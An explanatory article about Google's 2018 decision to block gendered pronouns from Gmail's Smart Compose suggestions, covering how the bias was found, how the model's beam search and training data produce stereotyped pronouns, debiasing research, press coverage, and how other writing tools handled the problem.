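# Google's block on gendered pronouns in Gmail Smart Compose (2018)

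## What did Google block in Gmail, and when?

Smart Compose is a feature of Gmail, Google's email service, that suggests how to finish the sentence a user is typing. Google launched it in May 2018 and blocked it from suggesting gendered pronouns, such as "he", "him", "she" or "her". Users could still type these pronouns themselves. Google had found a problem in January, when a researcher typed a sentence about meeting an investor and Smart Compose suggested a follow-up question containing "him". Google did not mention the block at the launch, and the public learned of it from a Reuters report in late November 2018.

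### What Smart Compose does

When a user types "Have a" on a Friday, Smart Compose may suggest "good weekend" in grey after the cursor. The user can press Tab to accept the suggestion or keep typing to ignore it. *The Next Word* (Seabrook, 2019), a New Yorker article, takes this example from Paul Lambert, the product manager who oversaw Smart Compose at Google. Lambert explained that the same suggestion is much less likely on a Tuesday. Many suggestions are more routine. KPBS's *Google Tweaks Email Program That Assumed An Investor Was Male* (2018), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, gives the example of "soon as possible" appearing after a user types "as".

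Smart Compose can connect Fridays with weekends without a hand-written rule because its suggestions come from a language model, a program that estimates how likely each possible next word is. The model learns those estimates from a large body of text, called its training data. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019), the paper in which Google's engineers described the system, says the training data were emails written by Gmail users, including about eight billion in English. Seabrook reported that the emails covered a year of messages from Gmail.com and excluded those of customers of G Suite, Google's office software for organisations. Privacy rules kept everyone on the project from reading the emails, so typing test sentences was one of the few ways to see what the model had learned.

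Smart Reply, an older feature that Google announced in *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), offers a few short ready-made answers to an incoming message, such as "Sounds good" or "Got it!". Chen and colleagues explain that it does this once per message, drawing from a fairly small list that people have vetted, whereas Smart Compose generates a new suggestion at almost every keystroke. People can remove a bad answer from Smart Reply's list, but they can't review everything Smart Compose might suggest.

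### The sentence about an investor

Paresh Dave, a Reuters reporter in San Francisco, made Google's account of the discovery public in *Fearful of bias, Google blocks gender-based pronouns from new AI tool* (2018). He drew on interviews with Lambert and other Google product leaders. Global News also ran the full text under the title *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*.

Lambert said that in January 2018 a Google research scientist typed "I am meeting an investor next week" and Smart Compose suggested the follow-up question "Do you want to meet him?" The sentence didn't indicate the investor's gender. Chen and colleagues later published almost the same example, along with one in which the word "nurse" led the feature to suggest "her".

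About 15 engineers and designers worked on Smart Compose. By Lambert's account, they tried several workarounds, but none was both unbiased and worthwhile. The team then chose the strictest option, which was to have Smart Compose make fewer suggestions by withholding any that contained a gendered pronoun.

Lambert said the block removed fewer than 1% of the suggestions Smart Compose would otherwise have made. That figure includes suggestions in which the pronoun would have been right, such as in a message about the writer's sister, so it doesn't measure how often the model guessed wrong.

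Lambert accepted that loss because "not all 'screw ups' are equal". People were used to silly mistakes from their phones' autocorrect, but Lambert told Dave that gender was a "big, big thing" to get wrong. Prabhakar Raghavan, who had overseen the engineering of Gmail and other services until he was promoted shortly before the report, said: "The only reliable technique we have is to be conservative." Both were explaining their own company's decision, and neither described the failed workarounds in the report, so it is hard for an outsider to judge how close the team came to something better. Dave wrote that Google also had a commercial motive. It wanted to show that it understood the subtleties of AI better than its competitors did, partly to win customers for its cloud computing, advertising and hardware.

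### A launch without a word about pronouns

On 8 May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demonstrated Smart Compose at Google I/O, the company's developer conference. *Google’s New ‘Smart Compose’ Feature Will Use AI to Write Emails* (Korosec, 2018) described how the feature used the subject line "taco Tuesday" to help write the message. On the same day, *SUBJECT* (Lambert, 2018), a post on Google's blog, announced Smart Compose as a tool for writing emails from scratch. Smart Reply, which had come to Gmail the year before, only helped with replies.

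To get Smart Compose at first, users had to switch to the new version of Gmail and then turn on a setting called "experimental access". By 15 May, according to The Next Web's *How to try Gmail’s AI-powered Smart Compose feature* (2018), the feature was live for these users, though it could take a while to appear.

Google's technical post followed on 16 May. In *Smart Compose*, Wu (2018) explained how the model worked and also discussed fairness. Wu wrote that language models can reflect human biases and so can produce unwanted associations and sentence completions. These associations are so embedded in ordinary language, according to Wu, that they present "a considerable challenge" to anyone building such a model. Wu said Google was looking for ways to reduce bias in its training procedures. The post doesn't mention pronouns. If Google's later account is right, the block was already in force,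 so the post described the general problem but omitted the one concrete measure Google had taken against it.

On 26 September, Google extended Smart Compose to its business customers and switched it on by default. The announcement, *Smart Compose in Gmail now available for G Suite* (2018), did not mention the pronouns either.

### What Reuters reported in November

Dave's report went out at about 10 p.m. on 26 November in San Francisco, when it was already 27 November on the US east coast, so both dates are in use.

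Gmail had 1.5 billion users at the time, and Lambert told Dave that Smart Compose assisted on 11% of messages sent from Gmail.com worldwide. At that scale, a mistake in even a tiny fraction of suggestions reaches many people.

Google also had its own reasons to be nervous. In 2015 its Photos app, which labels pictures automatically, tagged a black couple as "gorillas". According to BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, the software developer Jacky Alcine, one of the two, raised it with Google on Twitter, and the company said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry" and was working on longer-term fixes. One of those fixes became public in January 2018, the same month the Google scientist typed the sentence about the investor. For WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), journalists loaded 40,000 images into the app and searched them for animals.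 They found pandas and poodles but got no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked the words. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reported that the app still could not find gorillas.

The second embarrassment came in December 2016, when the Guardian journalist Carole Cadwalladr reported that Google's search autocomplete had suggested "are jews evil" to someone who typed "are jews". Google removed the suggestion within hours of hearing about it, according to CBS News' *Google changes its anti-Semitic autocomplete suggestions* (2016), and also removed "are women evil". It kept a suggestion that Muslims are bad and did not explain why it had changed only some of the phrases.

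In both of these cases, outsiders found the fault in a public product and Google fixed it under pressure. With Smart Compose, a Google employee found the fault before outsiders did, and Lambert told Dave about several organised efforts to find such problems. Google ran tests that its AI ethics team had developed to uncover new biases. A team that normally dealt with spam and abuse looked for "juicy" gaffes by thinking as a hacker or a journalist might. Employees outside the United States checked for local cultural problems, and their work was about to grow because Google was preparing Smart Compose in Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and French. Raghavan said that the work needed a lot of human oversight because what counts as inappropriate differs between languages.

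Google already kept expletives, racial slurs, and mentions of tragic events and its business rivals out of its predictive features. The pronoun rule differed in covering some of the most common words in English. The problem was that Smart Compose could apply a word like "him" to a person whose gender the model could not determine, not that the word itself was offensive.

Google also applied the rule to Smart Reply, changing its list of ready-made answers. Deseret News' *He said, she said*, a January 2019 follow-up, also described the block as covering both features, but relied on Reuters for this.

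The engineers gave their own account in the summer of 2019, more than a year after the launch. Chen and colleagues wrote that while testing their models they had found "instances of gender-occupation bias", a tendency to link a job with one gender. To limit the impact, they had removed any suggestion with a gendered pronoun. They had no better replacement for the block yet and were still exploring "algorithmic approaches to handle bias".

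It is unclear whether Google has since lifted the block. The company still offers Smart Compose, now in five languages. Its current help page, *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, warns that language models can reflect human biases but does not mention pronouns. Gmail also has a newer tool, Help me write, which drafts and improves whole emails with Google's Gemini models. Sood (2026) reported in *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users* that Google began extending Help me write to more workplace and school accounts in November 2026.

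### Two errors in the coverage

Many outlets rewrote Dave's report within a day or two, and two mistakes spread with the rewriting.

A Google spokesperson told Mashable that the company noticed gender bias in Smart Compose in January 2018 and took measures against it before the feature launched in May. On that account, the public version never suggested "him" or "her", and only people testing it inside Google saw such suggestions. Two news reports gave the impression that Google took the pronouns away from users in November 2018. One was Engadget's *Google pulls gender pronouns from Gmail Smart Compose to reduce bias* (2018). The other was *Google removes pronouns from Gmail 'smart compose' feature*, in which Griffin (2018) told readers of the Independent that the feature would "no longer" help them with gendered pronouns.

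The date comes from Google, which had an interest in appearing to have acted early, but it fits the rest of the record. Lambert had already given January as the month of discovery, and Chen and colleagues place the discovery in testing. The confusion is understandable, because Dave wrote of a "new policy" and the engineers themselves wrote "removed". That word is accurate if it refers to what the model produced in tests. It may also be accurate for Smart Reply, which had been in public use for years before anyone typed the sentence about the investor. If Smart Reply's list contained answers with "him" or "her", its users lost those answers.

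The second mistake concerns who found the problem. Ubergizmo's *Google removes gender pronouns from Gmail Smart Compose* (2018) said Lambert typed the sentence. Business Insider India's *Gender is a ‘big, big thing’ to get wrong* also said he was writing to a female investor when the suggestion appeared. Dave credited an unnamed research scientist, and NPR and Mashable also credited a researcher. The mistake probably came from Dave's sentence, which names Lambert, then mentions the scientist, then says "he typed", so a hasty reader could take "he" to be Lambert.

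Dave's report gives no basis for describing the investor as a woman. Dave wrote that Smart Compose had suggested "him" instead of "her", which a rewriter could misread as meaning that "her" was correct. Making the investor a woman turns the episode into a case of misgendering, which means referring to a particular person by a gender that is not theirs. The scientist reported a guess about an investor whose gender was not stated, and that guess would have been just as unfounded if the investor had turned out to be a man.

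## Why did Smart Compose suggest "him" for an investor?

Smart Compose most likely suggested "him" because the emails it was trained on used male pronouns for investors more often than female ones. It also showed only its most probable suggestion, so a user would never see "her" as long as "him" was even slightly more probable. Google's engineers gave no counts of the pronouns in those emails, so the claim about the training data is an inference, but research on other text supports it.

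### From a typed sentence to a suggestion

Before training the model, Chen and colleagues cleaned their roughly eight billion English messages and set aside a fifth for testing. The cleaning incidentally removed some of the best clues to a person's gender by deleting greetings such as "Hi John" and closings such as "Best regards, Mary", and replacing personal names elsewhere with a placeholder. Common job titles remained because the model's vocabulary consisted of the 50,000 most frequent English words.

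During training, the engineers adjusted the model to give the highest possible probability to the words people had written next. The version they put into Gmail is a recurrent neural network, which processes a text one word at a time and carries forward a numerical summary of everything so far. The summary lets "investor" influence a pronoun eight words later.

Smart Compose also uses the subject line, the date and time, the user's region and, in a reply, the previous email. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two replies that both begin "I will work on T". Smart Compose suggests "Thursday" if the previous email was about Thursday and "Tuesday" if it was about Tuesday.

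This context could reveal an investor's gender, but the model uses it crudely. It represents each word as a list of numbers and, as Wu explained, averages the lists for the subject line and for the previous email to save time, which loses the order of the words. A single "she" in a long previous email would probably have little effect on the average, and nothing would connect it to the investor. Every user also had the same model at this stage, because Google was still working on versions adapted to each person's writing.

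Smart Compose builds a suggestion one word at a time, using beam search. After "I am meeting an investor next week", the model estimates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. The search keeps the few most probable openings, extends each with its most likely next words, keeps the best results and repeats. A candidate is finished when it reaches the end of a sentence or a maximum length. "Do you want to meet him" and "Do you want to meet her" could both still be among the candidates at the end.

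The search ranks its candidates by a confidence score, which measures how probable the whole suggestion is, adjusted for its length. Smart Compose shows only the top candidate, and only if its score is above a triggering threshold. The engineers set this threshold according to how often they wanted suggestions to appear. It does not depend on how much harm a wrong suggestion would do.

### The investor and the nurse

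When Chen and colleagues replaced "an investor" with "a nurse" in their test sentence, the suggested pronoun changed from "him" to "her". Nothing else in the sentence changed, so the job must account for the difference. If the models had suggested "him" just because it is more common in email overall, they would have suggested it for the nurse too.

Still, this is one pair that the engineers chose as an illustration. They didn't say how many jobs they had tested or how often the pronoun matched the stereotype.

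In the text that Global News ran, Dave wrote that men have long dominated fields such as finance and science, so a system trained on human sentences would link an investor or an engineer with "he" or "him". The model can form this link if "investor" and "him" appear together often enough in those sentences, even if it has no facts about the finance industry.

Wu's post cited *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), which had measured such links in text from the web. The study used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of about 300 numbers based on the words that occur around it, so words that appear in similar surroundings get similar lists. These embeddings were computed from about 840 billion words.

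For each of 50 occupations, the researchers calculated how similar its list was to the lists for eight female words, including "she", "her" and "woman", and for eight male words, including "he", "him" and "man". They then worked out:

association with women = (average similarity to the female words − average similarity to the male words) ÷ standard deviation of all 16 similarities

Finally, they compared the results with the percentage of women in each occupation, taken from American labour statistics for 2015. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, so word patterns alone gave a fairly accurate picture of which jobs women do.

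The study supports the general explanation but did not test the word "investor". The 50 occupations it used, listed in an earlier draft with the same title (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), include "nurse" but not "investor". Even if the correlation were perfect, the percentage of women among investors would not reveal the gender of the one a user is meeting next week.

### How a tendency in the data becomes a rule on the screen

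Suppose, for example, that 80% of the gendered pronouns for investors in the training data are male. If the model gives "him" a probability of q and "her" the rest, its average score in training is 0.8 × ln q + 0.2 × ln(1 − q). This is highest when q is 0.8, so training pushes the model towards the proportion in its data. But Smart Compose shows users only the top candidate, which would be "him" every time.

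Suppose 1,000 users are writing about 1,000 investors, 800 men and 200 women. If Smart Compose suggests "him" to every user, it is wrong 200 times, and every mistake is about a woman. The table compares this with two other ways of choosing the pronoun.

| Way of choosing | Wrong about the 800 men | Wrong about the 200 women | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable pronoun | 0 | 200 | 200 |
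| "Him" at random in 80% of cases, "her" in the rest | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| A coin toss | 400 | 100 | 500 |

Always choosing the most probable word makes the fewest mistakes, so it is a sensible rule for most of what people type. But if the pronoun in a given context is "him" 80% of the time, the rule chooses "him" every time.

Guessing one person's gender wrong is a different fault from repeating a stereotype across many guesses. In the example, 200 users see a wrong guess, but all 1,000 see a suggestion that treats an investor as a man. The coin toss makes the most wrong guesses but doesn't link investors with either gender. Higher accuracy wouldn't remove the stereotype. If 950 of the 1,000 investors were men, "him" would be wrong only 50 times, but Smart Compose would still suggest it to everyone.

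### Why the triggering threshold did not catch the pronoun

Smart Compose shows nothing when its confidence score is too low, so an uncertain pronoun might keep a suggestion off the screen. Chen and colleagues describe the score as a "length-normalized log conditional probability" but don't give the formula. The phrase most naturally means the average of the logarithms of the words' probabilities.

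Continuing the invented example, suppose the model gives each of the five words in "Do you want to meet" a probability of 0.9 and gives "him" a probability of 0.8. The score is then:

(5 × ln 0.9 + ln 0.8) ÷ 6 ≈ −0.125

This corresponds to an average of about 0.88 per word. If "him" had been as probable as the other words, the average would have been 0.90, so the pronoun's lower probability barely reduces the score. Even if "him" had a probability of only 0.5, the average would be about 0.82.

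Without the adjustment for length, the score would depend on the product of all six probabilities, about 0.47 here, and long suggestions would usually score lower than short ones. But the adjustment also lets five easy words make up for one doubtful word. If the user had already typed "Do you want to meet", the suggestion would be "him" alone, with an average of 0.80. A threshold equivalent to 0.85 would block that single word but allow the whole question.

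Raising the threshold would not solve this. A harmless six-word phrase in which each word has a probability of 0.87 would score lower than the question about the investor, so any threshold that stopped the question would also stop the harmless phrase. A stricter test of the pronoun alone would hold back pronouns for jobs that men and women do in similar numbers but let through those for jobs with the greatest gender imbalance, where the stereotype is strongest.

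### Gender-occupation bias in newer models

Newer language models still link jobs with genders, but many now invent more female characters than male ones. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write the opening of a story about a character with a given job. The study requested 75 stories from each model for each of 106 jobs and inferred the characters' gender from their names. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 jobs, and men did in only five.

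The order of the jobs still reflected stereotypes. When the researchers ranked the jobs by their share of male characters, the ranking resembled one based on people's ratings of how male each job seems. For all ten models, it was closer to those ratings than to the gender make-up of the American workforce.

The researchers suspected that the extra women came from the training that companies give a model, after it has learned to predict text, to make it helpful and inoffensive. They pointed to GPT-2 XL, an older model without this training, which made the main character a man in 82% of its stories. This is weak evidence, because GPT-2 XL differs from the newer models in many other ways.

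Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) were able to test the idea more directly in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. They used OLMo 3 7B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released a version from each stage of training. Four versions generated 9,600 stories between them about people in 15 jobs. The instructions didn't specify gender, and another language model classified the gender of each character.

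The three later versions had 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times the odds of portraying a woman, compared with the version that had only learned to predict text. If that first version portrayed women half the time for a given job, odds 3.14 times as high would raise the share to about 76%. Jobs still differed widely, with secretaries and nurses the most likely to be women and mechanics and carpenters the least.

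The first version already portrayed women more often than their share of the American workforce in nearly every job the researchers checked, so further training doesn't explain the whole pattern. The idea that a model reproduces the proportions in its text fits the investor example, but it doesn't explain the increase after further training. In the data for the first stage of that training, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most of the 15 jobs appeared mainly with men.

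Writing a story about an invented person also differs from helping with a message about a real one. Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) came closer to what happens in Gmail in *ProText*. They collected 640 short texts from 100 English speakers and had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite them, once as journalism and once as humour. When a text didn't indicate a person's gender, the models often added one, following stereotypes such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For neutral descriptions such as "healthcare worker", they tended to use "he".

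Both models had favoured women in the storytelling study, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the task. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) compared 22 models and also found that most strongly favoured "he" for jobs associated with men. Kotek and colleagues ran their tests in April 2025, and later models may behave differently.

The models in *ProText* changed a person's gender in fewer than 5% of cases when the original text contained "he" or "she". A stated pronoun prevents this less reliably when a text mentions several people. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models short passages in which, for example, a technician is "they" and a customer is "she", and examined which pronoun the models chose when the technician came up again.

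The researchers swapped parts of a model's internal calculations between passages and identified three influences on the choice of pronoun: the pronoun the passage had used for the technician, the most recent pronoun, and the stereotype that technicians are men. A combination of the three accounted for between 91% and 99.5% of the models' choices, so the stereotype influenced the choice even when the passage had already supplied the right pronoun.

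## Why did Google block the words instead of correcting the model?

Google has never named the workarounds it tried, so outsiders can't know exactly why they failed. The methods that researchers had published by about 2018 reduced gender-occupation bias but did not reliably remove it. Even a perfectly balanced model could have suggested the wrong pronoun for an investor if the email gave no clue to the person's gender. Blocking gendered pronouns prevented such errors and removed fewer than 1% of Smart Compose's suggestions.

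The nearest thing to a list of options from Google is *Text Embedding Models Contain Bias* (Packer, Halpern and colleagues, 2018), a post for software developers published on 13 April, between the discovery and the launch. It describes a hypothetical developer whose messaging app suggests replies. In reply to "Did the engineer finish the project?", the app ranks "Yes he did" above "Yes she did". The developer could accept the bias, offer both replies, retrain the app's word representations with a published bias-reduction method, or correct the part of the app that ranks the replies. The post doesn't list blocking pronouns as an option, and it includes a warning that no "silver bullet" exists. It doesn't mention Gmail, so it shows which options some Google researchers knew about but not which ones the Smart Compose team tried.

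### Removing a gender direction

The post cited a bias-reduction method from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016). The method works on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that Caliskan and colleagues used to measure links between jobs and genders. Subtracting the list for "he" from the list for "she" gives a direction, and subtracting "man" from "woman" gives a similar one. The researchers combined ten such pairs into one gender direction, g, with a length of 1.

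For every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", they worked out how far its list leaned along g and took that part away:

neutral list = original list − (original list · g) × g

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. A further step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally close to both.

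To test the method, the researchers used the embeddings to generate 150 analogies based on "she" and "he" and asked people to judge them. The share that most judges found stereotyped fell from 19% to 6% after the adjustment. For "he is to doctor as she is to", the original embeddings gave "nurse" and the adjusted ones gave "physician". Scores on standard tests of word meaning hardly changed.

The method was less suitable for a language model. Bolukbasi and colleagues themselves pointed out that such a model should assign a higher probability to "to grandfather a regulation" than to "to grandmother a regulation", and that treating the two words alike loses this distinction.

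*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reports a bigger problem with using the method on a recurrent neural network, the general type of model used in Smart Compose. Removing the gender direction after training cut the model's gender-occupation bias by 72%, but its perplexity rose from 83 to 1,128. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and a value of 83 is like choosing among 83 equally likely words. The rest of the network had adapted to the original numbers, so changing them made its predictions much worse.

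Removing the direction before training did less damage, but it also reduced the bias less. When Lu and colleagues tried this on a program that works out which words in a text refer to the same person, the bias fell by only 15%, because the program relearned much of it from the training text.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) later showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that much of the bias also survives in the adjusted embeddings. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations, half male and half female, and had a program sort them into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the original associations with 99.9% accuracy before the gender direction was removed and 92.5% after. "Nurse" was no longer closer to words like "she" than to words like "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". In another test, a program trained on 1,000 words identified the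 original gender association of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy.

A language model can use these remaining patterns. If "her" often follows "receptionist" in the training data, the model can also link "her" to "nurse" because "receptionist" and "nurse" have similar lists.

### Training on gender-swapped sentences

Another approach, called counterfactual data augmentation, is to change the training data. For each sentence that contains gendered words, engineers add a copy with the genders swapped. If the data contains "The investor said he was late", they add "The investor said she was late". Each job then appears equally often with each pronoun.

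Swapping gendered words takes some knowledge of grammar. "Her" must become "him" in "I met her" but "his" in "I read her email". Names are also a problem, since swapping "queen" turns "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth". Lu and colleagues therefore tested a careful version, which handled these cases, and a crude one, which swapped every word on their list.

The researchers measured bias by comparing how probable a job was after "He is a" and after "She is a". In the original model, the two probabilities differed by about 5.5% on average. Careful swapping reduced the bias by 46% and crude swapping by 85%. Perplexity rose by less than one point in both cases.

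These results are much better than those from removing the gender direction, but they don't show that swapping would have worked in Gmail. Lu and colleagues tested which job follows a pronoun, whereas Smart Compose had to choose a pronoun after a job. They also trained on only 36,718 sentences, while Google trained Smart Compose on roughly 6.4 billion English messages. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists two practical drawbacks of swapping: good sets of gendered word pairs can take a lot of work to compile, and the training data roughly doubles. Privacy rules would also have kept Google's team from reading the swapped emails to see whether they still made sense.

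The method was also very new. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018), published in April, described a related technique for programs that match pronouns to people. Lu and colleagues' paper came out in July, two months after Smart Compose launched.

### Why a balanced model would still have to guess

If swapping had worked perfectly, "him" and "her" would have been equally probable after the sentence about the investor. In the previous section's invented example, where each of the other five words had a probability of 0.9, this would lower the question's average probability per word only from about 0.88 to 0.82. With a triggering threshold equivalent to 0.80, Smart Compose would still suggest the question, but it would choose a real person's pronoun at random. Balancing the model would remove the stereotype but, as with the 1,000 investors earlier, produce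 more wrong guesses than always suggesting "him".

Balance could still have helped as part of a solution. Swapping turns "my sister" and "her" into "my brother" and "him", so the model can still learn that the pronoun has to match. In a balanced model, a probability near 0.5 would suggest that the email hadn't revealed the person's gender, and a probability near 1 would suggest that it had. Google could then have allowed only pronouns with a probability above, say, 0.99. But this would require nearly perfect balance for every job, because if enough bias remained, "her" could exceed the threshold after "nurse" from the stereotype alone.

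### How the block works

Google's block is an output filter, which withholds certain words from users without changing the model. The model can still link "investor" with "him", but Smart Compose doesn't suggest the pronoun.

Chen and colleagues mention two ways of filtering. In one, Smart Compose can drop words during beam search if they are offensive or "otherwise undesirable for product reasons". If it drops "him" and "her" after "Do you want to meet", the search continues with other words, and a different suggestion may rank highest.

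The passage about gender bias describes removing whole suggestions that contain a gendered pronoun. Taken literally, this means Smart Compose finishes its search, finds "him" in the top suggestion and shows nothing. The paper doesn't specify which method the team used for pronouns.

Users often would not be able to tell the difference. If "up" had a probability of 0.05 after "Do you want to meet", the average for "Do you want to meet up" would be about 0.56 per word, far below a threshold equivalent to 0.80. Another wording would appear only if its own average passed the threshold.

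Smart Compose had to respond within 60 milliseconds at least 90% of the time. Either kind of filter takes almost no time because it checks words against a short list. Working out whom an email is about, and whether it reveals that person's gender, would take longer and could go wrong.

### Weighing a wrong guess against silence

Lambert's reason for the block, that some mistakes are worse than others, can serve as the basis for a simple rule. Let p be the chance that a suggested pronoun is right, b the benefit if it is right and h the harm if it is wrong. Showing nothing brings neither benefit nor harm. The average value of a suggestion is pb − (1 − p)h, so Smart Compose should show it only if:

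h/b < p/(1 − p)

When p is 0.8, the right-hand side is 4, so the harm of a wrong pronoun must be less than four times the benefit of a right one. When p is 0.99, the harm must be less than 99 times the benefit. Google published no estimates of b or h, but the benefit of suggesting "him" is small, since it saves the user three letters. If the harm were 50 times the benefit, the pronoun would need to be right more than 98% of the time.

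*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for testing language models. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence a model should have before answering. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

This rule supports withholding "him" for the investor, but it doesn't justify blocking every gendered pronoun. In a message about the writer's sister, "her" could easily be right more than 99% of the time, yet the block removes that suggestion too. *Who Wrote this?* (2022), a paper about smart replies at work, describes the block as great against gender bias but "an obvious vocabulary restriction".

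The case for a complete ban is stronger if a stereotype does harm even when the guess is right. Suppose every pronoun guessed from a job title does an additional harm, s. The average value of the suggestion then falls to pb − (1 − p)h − s. If s is at least as large as b, the suggestion is never worth showing, however accurate it is.

Google would then want to block pronouns guessed from jobs and keep those that the email supports, which was hard to do reliably in 2018. Zhao and colleagues tested three kinds of program for matching pronouns to people, and all three did better when the right answer fitted a stereotype, by an average of 21.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Using such a program to decide which pronouns were safe could have brought the bias back.

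### What the block leaves untouched

The Verge's *Google removes gendered pronouns from Gmail’s Smart Compose to avoid AI bias* (2018) argued that Google "hasn't fixed much" and had only removed the opportunity for a mistake. The Next Web's *Google disables some Gmail smart suggestions* (2018) credited the company with catching the fault before users complained, but found it worrying that even Google would turn off a feature instead of fixing it. It compared the decision to the blocking of the gorilla label in Google Photos.

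The Verge was right that the model stayed biased. This matters less in Smart Compose than it might elsewhere, because the model affects people only through the words it suggests, which users can ignore. A pronoun filter would do little for a program that ranks job applicants. Gonen and Goldberg warned that such a program could learn to favour men from words that aren't openly gendered.

Words other than pronouns can also reveal an assumption about gender. Dave reported that phone keyboards from Google and Apple completed "police" as "policeman" and "sales" as "salesman". Those keyboards are separate from Smart Compose, but a filter that covers only pronouns would miss the same words in Gmail. Google could block those words too, but then Smart Compose wouldn't suggest them to users who wanted them.

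Other languages make a word list much harder to write. In *Smart Compose comes to Pixel 3 and four new languages*, Google announced that the feature would expand to Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. These languages mark gender on many nouns and adjectives, so a Spanish suggestion for "investor" must be either "inversor" or "inversora". Some suggestions may even require a guess at the user's gender, since a man writes "encantado" for "delighted" and a woman writes "encantada".

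Pronouns are also harder to isolate in Spanish and French. "Do you want to meet him?" can be "¿Quieres conocerlo?" in Spanish, where the verb ending "-lo" means "him". In French, "him" and "her" would be "le" and "la", which also mean "the", so banning them would block two of the most common words in the language. Chen and colleagues describe a shared model for the four languages that builds words from fragments, but they don't explain how they handled gender in it.

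The bias-reduction methods had the same difficulty. Bolukbasi and colleagues left languages with grammatical gender to future work. Swapping one noun for another of a different gender in such a language can require changes to the words around it. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019) addressed this problem.

### Was Google too sensitive?

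Dave reported that Google feared offending users by getting someone's gender identity wrong. But the example that prompted the block doesn't depend on anyone being transgender, because "him" would be wrong for any investor who was a woman. Some conservative coverage treated the block as a surrender to political pressure. The Western Journal's *Scared of Transgender Backlash, Google Blocks Use of Gender-Based Pronouns* called gendered pronouns "icebergs" and said Smart Compose had not conformed to "the sensibilities of the transgender era".

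Engadget thought Google might not have had much choice, because without limits on Smart Compose, an ordinary user could have run into the problem and caused a much bigger uproar. That risk explains why Google had to act before the launch, but it doesn't explain why Google chose a block, since successfully correcting the model would have protected the company just as well.

Toni Van Pelt, president of the National Organization for Women, an American campaign group, praised the block in an interview with Mashable. Van Pelt argued that a woman who sees an AI refer to an engineer as "him" may come to believe that only men make good engineers. Calvin Lai, a professor at Washington University in St. Louis who studies implicit bias, told Mashable that the block "leaves it up to the user to make up their own minds".

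*When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) is relevant to both arguments. It analyses short stories that 414 people wrote on a simulated phone keyboard, some with suggested words and some without. Without suggestions, people writing about a doctor made the doctor a man 6.33 times as often as a woman. The ratio was 7.56 when the suggestions followed the stereotype, which was not a significant change. It fell to 1.23 when the suggestions always made the doctor a woman.

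The stereotyped suggestions therefore had little effect on what people wrote. Baumler and Daumé did not test whether the suggestions changed what people believed, which was Van Pelt's concern. In the stories written without suggestions, people often supplied the stereotype themselves. That is less of a risk in Gmail, where someone writing about a meeting with an investor often knows who the investor is.

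## What did other writing tools do about the same problem?

Makers of other writing tools, including Google, kept offering suggestions but tried to avoid guessing a person's gender. LinkedIn used neutral words or the person's name. Google Translate and Android's keyboard offered more than one gender, and the startup Agolo looked for clues in the rest of the document. These methods worked best when the tool had something Smart Compose lacked, such as a known recipient or room for several options. The table shows what each tool would do after "I am meeting an investor next week".

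| Method | Result in Smart Compose | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral pronoun | "Do you want to meet them?" | "Them" could mean one investor or several |
| Person's name | No suggestion | The email doesn't name the investor |
| Both pronouns | "Do you want to meet him?" and "Do you want to meet her?" | Smart Compose shows only one suggestion |
| More context | The right pronoun, if the email reveals it | This email doesn't reveal it |

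### Neutral words and names

LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional networking site, had a Smart Replies feature for messages between members. Arpit Dhariwal, a product manager there, told Deseret News that LinkedIn didn't collect members' gender and that the feature used only neutral pronouns, such as "their" and "you". Dhariwal said using the name on a member's profile was more effective, as in "Thank you, Erica".

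This suits a reply because the recipient is known and the English word "you" has no gender. It is less useful when the message is about somebody else. The tool has no name to insert for an unnamed investor, and repeating a known name soon becomes awkward, as in "Erica said Erica would bring Erica's laptop".

"They" avoids that repetition, but Smart Compose couldn't simply replace "he" or "she" with it. The software would have to correct the grammar too, changing "he is late" to "they are late". Many readers would also find "they" odd in a message about the writer's sister.

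### Looking for more context

The New York company Agolo made software that summarised business documents. Its chief technology officer, Mohamed AlTantawy, told Deseret News that the software had difficulty matching pronouns to names, so it used as much of the document as possible.

AlTantawy gave the example "Andy and Alex met yesterday when she gave him the gift." A reader might assume that "she" is Andy because that name comes first. If the next sentence is "Alex is a great mother", the reader learns that Alex gave the gift. Agolo also checked a database of facts about companies, including the names and genders of prominent employees.

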